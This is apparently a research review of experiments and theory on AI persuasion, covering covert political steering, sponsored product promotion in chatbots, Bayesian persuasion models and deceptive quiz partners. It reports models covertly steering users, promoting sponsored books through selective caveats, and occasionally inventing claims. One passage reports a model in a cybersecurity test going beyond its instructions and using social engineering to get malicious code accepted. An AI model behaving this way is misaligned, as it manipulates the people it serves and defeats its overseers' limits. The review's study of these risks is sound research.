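Researchers built a chatbot much like the commercial ones, with web search, voice and a phone app, and invited nearly 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had a secret instruction to argue against each person's existing view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions. It could do this at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where the subject fitted naturally, such as in a conversation about jobs or taxes. The other two groups used an unmodified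 chatbot, and at the end one of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

Velez and colleagues chose basic income as the topic to make persuasion easy. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians on both sides have backed similar ideas, and it is relevant to everyday questions about money and work. The researchers expected nearly everyone in the covert group to see it mentioned, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economics story to every user's daily news and suggested money-related questions on the home page. By the end, 60% of the group had seen at least one mention, though the chatbot had raised the subject in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

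The researchers measured the results in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. They also worked out how support for a basic income of $1,500 a month would have changed if the question had been on a ballot.

| Outcome | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| The same shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
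| Shift in hypothetical vote | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Increase in rating the chatbot as "trying to persuade" | 0.13 SD | 1.55 SD |

The overt conversation had about ten times the effect of the covert campaign. The 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote was not statistically significant, and plausible values ranged from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 points in the intended one. The shift in attitude narrowly passed the test that Velez and colleagues had registered in advance, which was only for movement in the intended direction.

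Low exposure explains only a small part of the gap between the covert and overt effects. If only the 60% who saw a mention moved at all, the average effect on them was 0.034 / 0.60 ≈ 0.057 SD, about a sixth of the overt effect of 0.36 SD. Exposure thus explains a factor of about 1.7, and something else explains the remaining factor of about 6. Velez and colleagues instead divide by the 51 percentage points by which the instruction raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side, which gives a similar 0.068 SD.

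Part of the remaining gap comes from how little the chatbot said. In a typical conversation that raised a basic income, the sentences naming it totaled 54 words, compared with 212 in the overt chat. People who saw the assigned argument saw it in fewer than three conversations on average, so over eight weeks they probably read less about a basic income than the overt group read in one sitting. The arguments against it were also weaker, because the chatbot often acknowledged the policy's benefits before expressing doubts. The explanation that the chatbot said too little fits Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that a greater quantity of information is more persuasive. It fits less well with another result. People whose earlier chats offered more chances to bring up the policy had over twice as many persuasive conversations as those with the fewest, yet their opinions changed no more.

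Secrecy in itself doesn't seem to prevent persuasion. In a trial during the first four weeks, Velez and colleagues secretly instructed the chatbot to argue that social media is good for mental health and paid participants to discuss social media with it. Participants' attitudes moved by 0.17 SD relative to those of people whose chatbot gave a balanced account. The effect was five times as large as that of a hidden instruction later, when the chatbot had to wait for a relevant topic to come up.

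Timing also makes the tenfold difference look larger than it would be in practice. Velez and colleagues measured the overt effect straight after the conversation, but many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks earlier. The covert effect was 0.099 SD, nearly three times the overall figure, among people whose chats offered an opening in the 24 hours before the final survey. That group wasn't randomly chosen, so the comparison is only suggestive. The social media effect also faded, to 0.10 SD after three weeks and 0.03 SD about nine weeks after the instruction ended, so the overt effect would presumably have faded too. Velez and colleagues had planned to measure how much it faded in a second survey four weeks later, but cancelled the survey because the covert effect was so small.

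The experiment also bears on the second premise, that those who control such systems have reason to steer users. A company that tried it would gain little and might annoy its customers. People in the covert group rated the chatbot as slightly more biased than the control group did and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, but they trusted it as much and sent about as many messages. They were being paid to use it, so their message counts are a poor guide to whether paying customers would leave. Suspicion rose by only 0.13 points on a five-point scale, so the experiment doesn't show that people reliably notice this kind of steering.

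Velez and colleagues studied only one topic over eight weeks, so the effects may differ for other topics or longer periods. They expect smaller effects on issues where people already have firm views. But they changed only the chatbot's instructions, whereas a company could also train the model to persuade, which was the most effective method in the *Science* study. A company could also promote a general political outlook across many topics. This would give it far more opportunities to influence people, but would also give outsiders more chances to spot the bias.

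### Looking for effects outside experiments

Tadepalli found almost no signs of AI persuasion in politics, where they should be visible by now if AI is as persuasive as these experiments suggest. Campaigns in the 2026 US midterm elections spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that, yet Democrats beat their polls by about four points in key races. Some campaigns also used chatbots to text with voters. One reported that only 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10% to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

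The election result is weak evidence. AI-generated advertisements are single messages, which persuaded people less than conversations did in the experiments. Persuasion early in a campaign would already have shown up in the polls. Polls can also miss by four points for many reasons, which could hide a one-point shift towards Republicans.

The text messages are more informative because they show how quickly an audience shrinks. If a campaign texted a million voters, 17,000 would reply at the reported rate. Even if all of them moved by 21 percentage points, as people did after Velez and colleagues' overt conversation, the campaign would gain about 3,600 votes, or 0.36% of the people it contacted. This estimate is generous, because most of those who replied didn't stay long and opinions about candidates are probably harder to change than opinions about a basic income.

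This fits Simon's point about attention. People also rarely raise politics with a chatbot on their own. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation. People who do raise politics are likely to be the most politically engaged, and such people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

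But 3,600 votes could still decide a close race, and canvassers and phone volunteers also reach only a fraction of the people they try. The estimate Simon cites, that AI persuades voters more cheaply than traditional campaigning, already accounts for limited attention. If it is right, campaigns have reason to switch to AI even though most voters will ignore it.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. OpenAI's first report on such operations described five that used its models, none of which attracted much of a real audience. Some had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. This is evidence that being able to generate text easily isn't enough to attract readers. It is less informative about persuasion, since the operations reached hardly anyone and the report couldn't include any that OpenAI failed to catch.

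Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, agrees that the advantage probably doesn't extend outside the lab, but thinks AI's persuasive ability is surprisingly hard to measure. Linch's definition of persuasion also includes building relationships, capturing attention and making a subject appealing or unpleasant to think about, and a 14-minute debate with a stranger tests very little of this. Simon, in *AI is persuasive, but that’s not the real problem for democracy*, worries less about AI swinging elections than about a slow loss of trust in institutions, which an experiment on attitudes to ten policies would not detect.

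AISI's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reviews two years of the institute's own research, covering dozens of studies and more than 80,000 participants. It reports that AI can out-persuade experts in short text conversations. AISI funded Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments and employs several of the researchers, so this is not independent confirmation. The review also notes that reports of extremists and state-linked groups using AI to influence people don't show how well it works.

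The review also describes a model that targeted a single person. During a test in the summer of 2026, a model trying to solve a cybersecurity challenge went beyond its instructions and used social engineering, the manipulation of people to get past security, to try to get the maintainer of an open-source software project to accept malicious code. Reaching one maintainer, whose job includes reading messages from strangers, is easier than getting the attention of a million voters.

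## Can AI advice steer what people buy?

Shops can start persuading people through a chatbot more easily than political campaigns can. A campaign must first get voters to talk to its chatbot, whereas someone who asks which headphones to buy already wants advice. Salvi and colleagues cite industry estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% bought something with its help in December 2025.

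### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free plan and low-cost Go plan. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". The company labels each ad as sponsored, sets it apart from the answer, and shows none near sensitive topics such as health and politics. It chooses ads based on the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to ads. Advertisers see only totals, such as the number of views or clicks.

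ChatGPT's ad business has grown quickly, and by the end of August it was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, as OpenAI reported in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users, so ads were bringing in at most about a dollar per user per year, and OpenAI has a strong reason to make them more effective. By 21 October, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns and ads were available in 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

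EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates ads from answers. One system writes the reply. Another searches for ads that match the conversation, using a language model that reads the chat and suggests candidates. The ad system may therefore have a lot of information about what a user wants, but by this account it doesn't influence the reply. Users can't inspect either system, and OpenAI could change the design, so in the theory's terms the promise is a commitment of uncertain credibility.

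Google is adding ads to AI Mode, the conversational version of its search engine. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October the company announced ads in ten more countries and, in the United States, ads on follow-up questions as well as first ones. Google promised to label them clearly. According to *Google AI Mode ads appear as deep as the fourth follow-up question* (Rijo, 2026), American advertisers can't opt out of the ads on follow-up questions.

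Ad labels may not always be clear. *Google AI Mode Testing Blending All Products With Sponsored Products* (Schwartz, 2026) describes an apparent test in which Google mixed paid products with ordinary ones. Schwartz couldn't tell from the screenshots whether the items under the heading "All products" were ads.

Google has a financial reason to expand advertising in its AI products. *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth* (Southern, 2026) reports that growth in Google's search revenue slowed for a second consecutive quarter, and that the company gave AI Mode's lower ad earnings as one cause. Google may also bring ads to Gemini, its separate chatbot. In *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, Dosi (2026) found a Google DeepMind job posting that points to ads based on users' conversations.

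The companies sell positions beside the answer or among the results. Nothing in these announcements and reports suggests that either company has its model argue for a sponsor's product. Salvi and colleagues tested how much more a company could gain if its model also promoted sponsors' products.

### Choosing a book

Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one to receive after the study. The catalogue held 5,495 Kindle titles from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, at an average price of $7.40. Some participants used an ordinary search page, while the others each talked to one of five models current in January 2026: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Qwen3, Gemini 3 Pro or DeepSeek v3.2.

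Whenever a participant asked the chatbot for suggestions, the software gave the chatbot the five closest matches from the catalogue and randomly marked one as sponsored. The search page showed ten books at a time, with two random sponsored ones at the top. In both cases a fifth of the books were sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would pick a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

There were five groups of about 400 people:

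- *Search placement*: the search page, with sponsored books first and no labels.
- *Chat placement*: a chatbot that listed the sponsored book first but described every book neutrally.
- *Persuasion*: the same chatbot, with an instruction to persuade people to choose sponsored books.
- *Labelled persuasion*: the same instruction, but with a warning to participants that the chatbot would promote some products and a "Sponsored" label on each of them.
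- *Hidden persuasion*: an instruction to persuade people subtly, so that they would not notice.

| Group | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book after debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
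| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

Placement alone had little effect. On the search page, people chose sponsored books at a rate too close to 20% to distinguish from chance. When a chatbot merely listed sponsored books first, the rate was 26.8%, which was above chance but not clearly above the search page. Adding one instruction to persuade raised the chatbot's rate to 61.2%, with no clear differences among the five models. The large effect therefore came from the operator's instruction rather than the conversational format. That increase gives a company that now sells only placement an incentive to sell persuasion too.

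The labels lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. This does not show that labels don't work, because the standard errors that Salvi and colleagues report imply that the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. But even a 12-point fall would have left nearly half of participants choosing a sponsored book. Participants were also not randomly assigned to the two groups, because the unlabelled group took part in January and the labelled group took part in a separate study in February. Recruitment and software were the same, though, and a few weeks probably made little difference to people's taste in books.

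The labelled group also got a warning, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The models also sometimes presented sponsorship as a sign that a book was good or relevant.

When the AI hid its intent, sponsored picks fell to 40.7%, clearly below both the persuasion group and the labelled group, which was part of the same February study. A company that wanted to avoid notice would lose some sales, but it would still do much better than with placement.

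### What participants noticed

After choosing, participants said whether they had noticed any bias or promotion and, if so, which books the system had favoured. The detection score is the proportion of the books they named that were sponsored. Participants who reported noticing nothing scored zero.

Only 22.3% of the persuasion group reported any bias, although those who did were usually right about the books. Since 61.2% chose a sponsored book, at least 38.9% chose one without reporting bias, though some of them would have picked the same book anyway. In the hidden group, 14.6% reported bias.

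Placement influenced few people, so there was little to detect, and its very low scores are less worrying than they look. The score of 35.1% in the labelled group is also hard to interpret, because someone who saw the label but thought the chatbot's advice was fair could honestly have reported no bias and scored zero. The score therefore doesn't show that two thirds of people overlooked a label in plain view. Salvi and colleagues similarly suggest that people noticed the label but didn't connect it to the arguments they were reading.

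The labels roughly doubled the detection score, but people's choices barely changed. Detecting steering is not enough to discount it, because a reader who knows that a book is sponsored still has to work out which of the chatbot's sentences about the other four books to ignore.

### A dollar or the book

Participants could then keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no clear differences between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced participants, because people who had merely given in to pressure would have taken the cash more often.

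That conclusion is too strong. In a pilot that offered $2, nearly everybody took the money. So although participants had chosen their own books, which typically cost around $7, hardly any valued theirs at even $2, and most valued it at less than $1. When people care so little about an item, this kind of test can't easily detect whether they would have slightly preferred another. Salvi and colleagues also chose their sample size to detect differences of about 10 percentage points in which book people picked, so they could easily have missed a drop of a few points in the share who kept their book. The test rules out widespread regret, but buyers may still lose a little.

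People in the chat groups were more satisfied with the shopping experience than those who used the search page, but they were no more confident that the book would suit them and no more likely to expect to read it soon.

Next, Salvi and colleagues told participants what the experiment was about and which books were sponsored, then let them choose again between the book and the dollar. Most people stood by their choice, but in the three persuasion groups the share choosing the book fell by about 5 points, or roughly one in seven of those who had first chosen it.

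The 5 points apparently include people who just disliked learning that a chatbot was promoting things to them, whether or not it changed what they chose. That makes the figure a doubtful measure of how many people realised that they had picked the wrong book. In the chat placement group, the share fell by 3.2 points, although the chatbot had described every book neutrally and had shifted far fewer choices than the persuading chatbots. The labelled group's share fell as much as the other groups' shares, although that group had known about the promotion all along. The debriefing also presented the study as one about manipulation, which may have prompted some people to react.

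### How the models persuaded

Salvi and colleagues sorted the models' tactics into six ways of promoting a book and five ways of putting readers off one. Three language models then checked every description for each tactic, and a tactic counted only if all three agreed it was there.

In the persuasion group, superlatives and emotional language appeared 96 percentage points more often for sponsored books than for the rest. Links to the reader's tastes appeared 65 points more often, and plausible claims about a book's reputation that the catalogue couldn't confirm appeared 43 points more often. Claims that contradicted the catalogue were rare, and the gap was only 3 points.

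The models attached caveats or warnings to rival books 55 percentage points more often than to sponsored ones, and gave them flat descriptions that read like genre labels 42 points more often. Sponsored books got 67 more words on average than unsponsored ones.

Caveats about rival books were the best predictor of whether a reader chose a sponsored one. Other tactics being equal, readers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose a sponsored book when the model attached caveats to every rival and no sponsored book than when it treated them alike. The corresponding difference was 19 points for flat descriptions of rivals and 12 points for links to the reader's tastes. Praise had no clear association with readers' choices.

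Praise may still help sell books. The models praised nearly every sponsored book, so there were too few conversations without praise to estimate its effect reliably.

The figures also don't prove that the caveats caused the choices, because the models were responding to each reader and the influence may have run the other way. Suppose a reader says early on that she likes the sound of one of the unsponsored books. The chatbot will probably describe it at some length because she mentioned it, and she will probably choose it because she already liked it. Across many such conversations, thin descriptions of rivals would accompany sponsored picks even if the descriptions had no effect. To test whether the tactics caused the choices, researchers would have to assign them at random, for example by telling some chatbots only to praise and others only to add caveats.

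The hidden group's instruction shrank the gap in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8, in caveats from 55 to 38, and in personal links from 65 to 33. Sponsored picks fell by 20.5 points. If the associations are causal, the change in flat descriptions alone would explain about 6 of those points (34% of 19), more than any other single tactic. When they add measures of length and style, Salvi and colleagues can account for nearly all of the fall. But the instruction changed many things about the conversations at once, so this result supports the general idea that unequal description sells books but doesn't show which part of it increases sales.

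In the political experiments, the number of checkable claims predicted how far people's opinions moved. Quantity seems to matter in the bookshop too, but there what matters is how much more a model says about one book than about the others. A model can create that difference by saying less about competing books. The longer descriptions of sponsored books were also slightly less analytical in style than the other descriptions, so these models were not persuading readers with evidence as the political ones did.

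### Irrational readers, or near-equal books?

The 61% in this experiment is close to the 60% in the running example only by coincidence. The assistant in that example recommends every product that suits the buyer and only some that don't, so its recommendation is evidence that a product suits her. In the experiment, the software chose the sponsored book at random and the model promoted it whether or not it suited the reader. A reader who knew this would learn from the sales talk only which book was sponsored. If each of the five books had a 20% chance of being her best match beforehand, each would still have a 20% chance afterward. Bayesian persuasion therefore can't explain the result, because a rational reader who knew how the book was chosen would ignore the recommendation.

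If the chatbot truthfully mentions that the sponsored book is set in Lisbon, a reader who loves Lisbon has learned something useful. This is close to verifiable disclosure, with a sender that shares good news about one book and withholds it about the other four. In the standard disclosure model, buyers treat silence as bad news because a seller with good news would share it. But this chatbot had no reason to share good news about the unsponsored books, so a reader who took a flat description as a sign of a dull book was wrong to trust it as she would an honest adviser's.

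In the unlabelled groups, she was not obviously irrational to draw that conclusion, because nobody had told her that the assistant had a sponsor. If most assistants she has used describe books fairly, trusting this one is reasonable. She is mistaken about the sender's rule for choosing what to tell her, which the theory assumes she knows.

The labelled group is a better test, since those readers knew that the chatbot was promoting some of the books, and more than half still chose a sponsored one. Their choice was defensible, because they weren't told that the sponsored books had been picked at random. In ordinary markets, a sponsored product might be slightly better than average, because advertising is most profitable for products that people like once they have bought them.

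They may also have had little to lose. All five books closely matched what the reader had asked for, and all came from lists of readers' favourites. If the best one is worth 90 cents to a reader and the sponsored one 85, letting the chatbot decide costs her 5 cents and saves her looking up the other four. The keep-or-cash figures suggest that the stakes were about that small. The large shift in choices therefore doesn't rule out that the same people would firmly resist a bad sponsored product.

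Both explanations are probably true of some readers, but the experiment doesn't show how many readers each one fits. A follow-up could test this by sponsoring books that fit the request less and less well, in a group that knows about the sponsorship. If readers go along only because the books are nearly equal, they should quickly stop choosing the sponsored ones as the fit worsens. Salvi and colleagues note that they tested one cheap product in a single session, and that real advertisers, who would match products to people, might do better than random selection.

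### When the promoted option is worse

An earlier study, *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), did use options of unequal quality. It gave 233 people either financial decisions or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each financial scenario offered one good option and three harmful ones: a product that didn't exist, one that was more than the person needed, and one that would make the person dependent on it. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an assistant.

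One assistant tried to help, a second had a hidden aim to move the person towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same kind of aim plus a list of established psychological tactics. People switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of financial decisions with the helpful assistant, 61.4% with the second, and 59.6% with the third. The paper's abstract gives 35.8% and 62.3% for the first two, so the gap between them is either 33 points or 26. Switches to the good option fell from 31.7% to about 5%.

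So people sometimes follow an assistant even when the options aren't equally good. But the choices were hypothetical, so nobody stood to lose any money. Judging by the percentages, each financial group also had only about 40 people. And even with the helpful assistant, participants switched to a harmful option in more than a quarter of decisions. That is strangely high, and it means the harm can't have been obvious to them. The options may have looked nearly equal, even though the researchers had designed them not to be.

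The tactics made no clear difference to how often people switched, but they may have made the assistant's hidden aim easier to notice. Without prompting, 28.9% of people in the financial group with tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13.2% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. Most people in both groups still called the assistant helpful. As in the bookshop, most of the effect came from the aim the operator set, and the model pursued it without any sales training. But the assistant with the tactics did not rely only on selective emphasis, as it also made things up in 3.9% of its financial messages.

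### Steering with a question

In Li's simulated headphone shop, the assistant steers the choice only by asking whether comfort or battery life matters more, so it never learns whether the shopper cares about the quality on which the rival pair is better. Li's main test used the same kind of question about chairs, vacuums, laptops and tents. When a language model made the final recommendation, these questions made 12 of 40 choices worse and none better.

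Li also ran the test with a simple program that updates by Bayes' rule, and it lost almost exactly as much on average. The program made no reasoning errors, but it started with no information about which of the three qualities a shopper cared about. In the headphone example, a program that starts from an even spread of possible tastes would respond to "comfort" by putting a weight of about 1/2 on comfort, 1/6 on battery life and 1/3 on the quality that the assistant hadn't mentioned. Pair B, the comfortable one, then scores 0.71 after a small deduction for its higher price, and pair A scores 0.60.

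Both shoppers in Li's example care least about battery life, so both say "comfort", and the answer doesn't help tell them apart. A program with an accurate prior about shoppers would have gained no information from the answer. If the two kinds of shopper were equally common, it would have rated the two pairs almost the same. The question worked because the program's prior was wrong. A platform that has watched millions of customers will know much better than any one of them which questions nearly everybody answers the same way.

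It is unknown how often this would work in a real shop, because Li built all six product categories on a single template, with two products and one trade-off between them. No one has shown that a real platform does this, either. But the companies' promises to keep ads away from recommendations would be of little use to shoppers if sponsors could still influence the questions asked before those recommendations.

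### What real conversations record

All of this evidence comes from assigned tasks. In *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, Tannenbaum (2026) looked for persuasion in ordinary use. The conversations came from a database owned by Tannenbaum's employer, Aiso, which helps brands become more visible in AI answers. Of 317 conversations, 67 were about a purchase, and more than half of those were about hotels and other lodging.

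The assistants suggested options or places to buy in 52 of the 67 conversations. In one, the assistant steered the user away from a hotel they had named and towards somewhere more central. The assistants never advised against buying altogether. What the users did next is mostly unknown, because only 18 of the conversations contain another message from the user about the same purchase. No user in those 18 reported buying anything, committed to buying it, or gave up on the idea.

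The advice may have influenced purchases despite these zeros, because people who book a hotel seldom come back to tell the chatbot. A single AI system also did all the labelling, and no person checked it. The conversations date from April 2023 to July 2025, before ChatGPT carried ads, so they can't show the effect of sponsorship. They do show how much room an assistant has to steer choices, since it usually draws up the list of options itself and most users in this sample never replied to question it.

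Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of American adults who use AI at least occasionally said they had bought something because a chatbot recommended it. The same share said a chatbot had put them off a purchase. These figures include anyone who has had this happen even once, so the effect per conversation could still be small. If each shopping conversation had a 5% chance of leading to a purchase, independently of the others, about 58% of people (1 − 0.95¹⁷) would have bought something after 17 conversations. People may also misremember, or credit the chatbot with a purchase they would have made anyway.

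To measure the effect in real shops, researchers would need to link conversations to sales and compare users whose assistants had different instructions. Outsiders don't have the sales records and can't control the instructions. Platforms are gradually acquiring the sales records. In *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), OpenAI announced more tools and partnerships to help advertisers trace what their ads lead to, but those tools don't measure the answers that appear beside the ads.

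## When persuasion leaves people worse off

A company that uses an AI system to steer people expects to gain from it, but those people need not end up worse off. In the running example, the buyer knows that the assistant is designed to sell, follows its recommendations anyway, and on average does no worse than if she had never asked. Both this result and the ways it can fail apply beyond the example.

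### Why a well-informed buyer cannot lose on average

A decision is right if the buyer buys a product that suits her or turns down one that doesn't. Without advice, she never buys, so she is right about the 70 products out of 100 that don't suit her. Under the assistant's best scheme, she buys 60 products, 30 of which suit her, and rightly turns down the other 40, so she again gets 70 right. If the assistant told her everything it knew, she would get all 100 right.

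No scheme can take her below 70 as long as she knows the scheme and updates correctly. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, give the standard reason, which is that she can always ignore the message. The full argument has three steps:

1. Let *a*₀ be the action she would take without a message. After message *s*, she takes the action that is best given her posterior μₛ, so she expects to do at least as well as with *a*₀.
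2. If she stuck to *a*₀ whatever the message, she would do exactly as well on average as with no message at all, because her posteriors average to her prior.
3. By choosing the best action each time, she therefore does at least as well on average as she would with no message.

In symbols, with E[· | μ] for the expected value under belief μ:

Σ τ(μₛ) × maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, ω) | μₛ] ≥ Σ τ(μₛ) × E[*u*(*a*₀, ω) | μₛ] = E[*u*(*a*₀, ω) | μ₀]

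This guarantee holds only on average. Thirty of every 100 buyers end up with a product that doesn't suit them and would have done better not to ask. Another 30 get a suitable product they would otherwise have missed, so with equal stakes the gains and losses cancel out. The benchmark is also low, since 30 more of every 100 buyers would have decided correctly if the adviser had told them everything. And the guarantee covers only losses, so someone who accepts it can still object to being manipulated.

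### How much a self-interested adviser can help

The buyer in the shop gains nothing from the assistant's best scheme, but someone with several related questions may gain a little. *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on this gain. In its model, a person guesses the answers to yes-or-no questions and scores a point for each correct guess. An AI system that knows the answers wants her to guess "yes" as often as possible, and it commits to a scheme that she knows. The shop example is the case with one question and a prior of 0.3.

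Yachbes and Tardos prove that the AI's best scheme can remove at most half of the errors a person would make on her own. If she would get 6 of 10 questions right, the scheme can raise that to at most 8. Since she can always expect to get at least half right, it can multiply her score by at most 3/2.

The proof starts by adding the two sides' scores. Each guess earns her a point if it is correct and earns the AI a point if it is "yes". Together they can earn two points when the true answer is "yes", but only one when it is "no". This caps their combined score, so the more points the AI earns from "yes" guesses, the fewer are left for her. In the shop, the cap is 1.3 points per buyer. The assistant's best scheme earns it 0.6 points from sales, so she can earn at most 0.7.

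The AI can always get a fair number of "yes" guesses with a trick. It draws a second set of answers at random from the prior and shows her both the true set and the random one without saying which is which. Wherever either set has a "yes", she thinks "yes" is at least as likely as "no", so she guesses "yes". The AI's best scheme must do at least as well as this trick, and subtracting the trick's score from the cap gives the limit.

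If the answers are independent, the AI can treat each question like a separate product in the shop, and she gains nothing. If they are linked, a message about one question can reveal something about another. Yachbes and Tardos give an example with six linked questions in which she would score 3.1 on her own and 3.9 under one of the AI's best schemes, a ratio of about 1.26. The true limit is therefore between 1.26 and 1.5.

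However, the AI in this example has no reason to choose the helpful scheme. Five of the six answers are equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and in the model she guesses "yes" when the odds are even. The AI can therefore get five "yes" guesses by revealing nothing, and no scheme can get it more than five. Yachbes and Tardos count the scheme that helps her most among those that suit the AI equally well, so their result is the most she might gain, and she can rely only on the 3.1.

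### A mistaken belief about the adviser's aims

Both results assume that the receiver knows the scheme. Suppose instead that the buyer believes the assistant is neutral and recommends only products that suit her, but it earns a commission and recommends everything. She buys every time and is right about only 30 products in 100, which is 40 fewer than with no advice.

| What the buyer gets | Products bought, out of 100 | Right decisions, out of 100 |
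|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 70 |
| The assistant's best scheme, which she knows | 60 | 70 |
| Everything the assistant knows | 30 | 100 |
| A recommendation every time, from an assistant she believes is neutral | 100 | 30 |

Her reasoning is correct given her belief that the assistant is neutral. A neutral adviser would never recommend an unsuitable product, so she concludes by Bayes' rule that a recommended product is certain to suit her. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model rules out this situation by assumption. The buyer is mistaken about the sender's aims, so learning about the commission would correct her mistake, but training in probability wouldn't. Once she knew about the commission, she could ignore the assistant and get back to 70 without working out what share of unsuitable products it recommends.

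A smaller mistake does less damage. If the assistant recommends every suitable product and a share *q* of the unsuitable ones, a buyer who follows its advice gets 100 − 70*q* of every 100 decisions right. That is fewer than the 70 she would get right without the advice once *q* exceeds 3/7. If she follows the advice thinking *q* is 3/7 when it is really a half, she gets 65 right, 5 fewer than without it.

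A buyer who distrusts and ignores a neutral adviser also loses out, because she stays at 70 when she could have reached 100. But she is no worse off than if she had no adviser, whereas misplaced trust can leave her worse off.

### Errors in updating

A buyer may also know the scheme and still draw the wrong conclusion from a message. Pan and colleagues study a receiver who underreacts, moving only a fraction α of the way from her prior to the correct posterior:

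her belief = (1 − α) × prior + α × correct posterior

They prove that the guarantee holds for any such receiver. In the shop example, a buyer who moves only halfway to the correct posterior won't buy until that posterior reaches 0.7, because only then does her own belief reach 0.5. So whenever she acts on a recommendation, the evidence is more than strong enough to justify it. If the assistant knows how she updates, its best scheme recommends unsuitable products to only about 13 buyers in 100 instead of 30, and about 87 decisions in 100 are right.

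The proof doesn't cover people who overreact, and the guarantee can fail for them. If a buyer's belief moves twice as far as it should, she will buy when the correct posterior is only 0.4. The assistant can then recommend 75 products, 45 of them unsuitable. Even though she knows exactly what the assistant is doing, she gets only 55 decisions right and ends up worse off.

It is less clear whether an underreacting receiver should want the sender to know about her bias. In an example from Pan and colleagues, she can do nothing, take a cautious option or take a bold one, which the sender likes best. If her beliefs move only a fifth as far as the evidence warrants, a sender who thinks she updates correctly provides evidence for the bold option that is too weak to change her choice, and she gets nothing. A sender who knows her bias gives up on the bold option and provides stronger evidence for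 the cautious one, which is worth 1/3 to her. If her beliefs move a third as far as the evidence warrants, the same misjudged evidence is enough to make her take the cautious option, and she gets 0.30. A sender who knows her bias then provides only as much evidence as it needs to, and she gets 0.25.

A sender who deals with the same person repeatedly can learn how strongly she reacts. In Pan and colleagues' method, the sender starts with evidence that is more convincing than necessary and weakens it in small steps until she refuses. It starts high because slightly too strong evidence loses it only a few sales, while slightly too weak evidence loses it all of them. The sender's total loss from not knowing her bias grows very slowly, and the main term in the formula less than doubles between a hundred rounds and a million. In the shop, the buyer would get better advice during this search than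 after it. The model assumes that she takes each message as it comes and never pretends to be harder to convince than she is, although a regular customer would have a reason to.

### What quiz takers gained and lost

To measure such losses in real people, researchers need decisions with right answers. Choosing an e-book in Salvi and colleagues' study had no right answer, and offering readers a dollar instead of their book was too crude a test to detect small losses. Liu, Salvi and colleagues used a quiz instead in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025). Each of 888 quiz takers answered ten questions, each with two possible answers, and earned money for accuracy. Some worked alone, while others discussed each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, or with a person who earned money for persuading them.

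For each question, the software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI, and that its input might not be helpful. The table shows the percentage of questions they got right.

| Partner | Partner argued for the right answer | Partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |
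| Paid human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% |

Claude helped people more than the human persuaders did when it was truthful and harmed them more when it was deceptive. Because pay depended on accuracy, its deception also cost people money. The 15-point loss is well below the 40 points in the shop because most people resisted. Claude's deception, on balance, turned about a fifth of the answers that would have been right into wrong ones, while its truthful persuasion corrected about two fifths of the answers that would have been wrong.

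These results fit the no-harm guarantee surprisingly well. If a partner is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, its recommendation carries no information, and a rational quiz taker who knew this would do about as well as someone working alone. Averaging the two columns gives about 69% with Claude and 70% with a human persuader, neither clearly different from the 70% for people without a partner. Participants did badly on the questions where Claude misled them, but gains on the other questions made up for most of the loss. They would have no such gains with an adviser that always has the same hidden aim.

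The Chinese model DeepSeek v3 had similar effects in a follow-up that included some questions on personal finance and conspiracy theories. Accuracy rose from 75.3% to 83.6% when the model was truthful and fell to 57.8% when it was deceptive.

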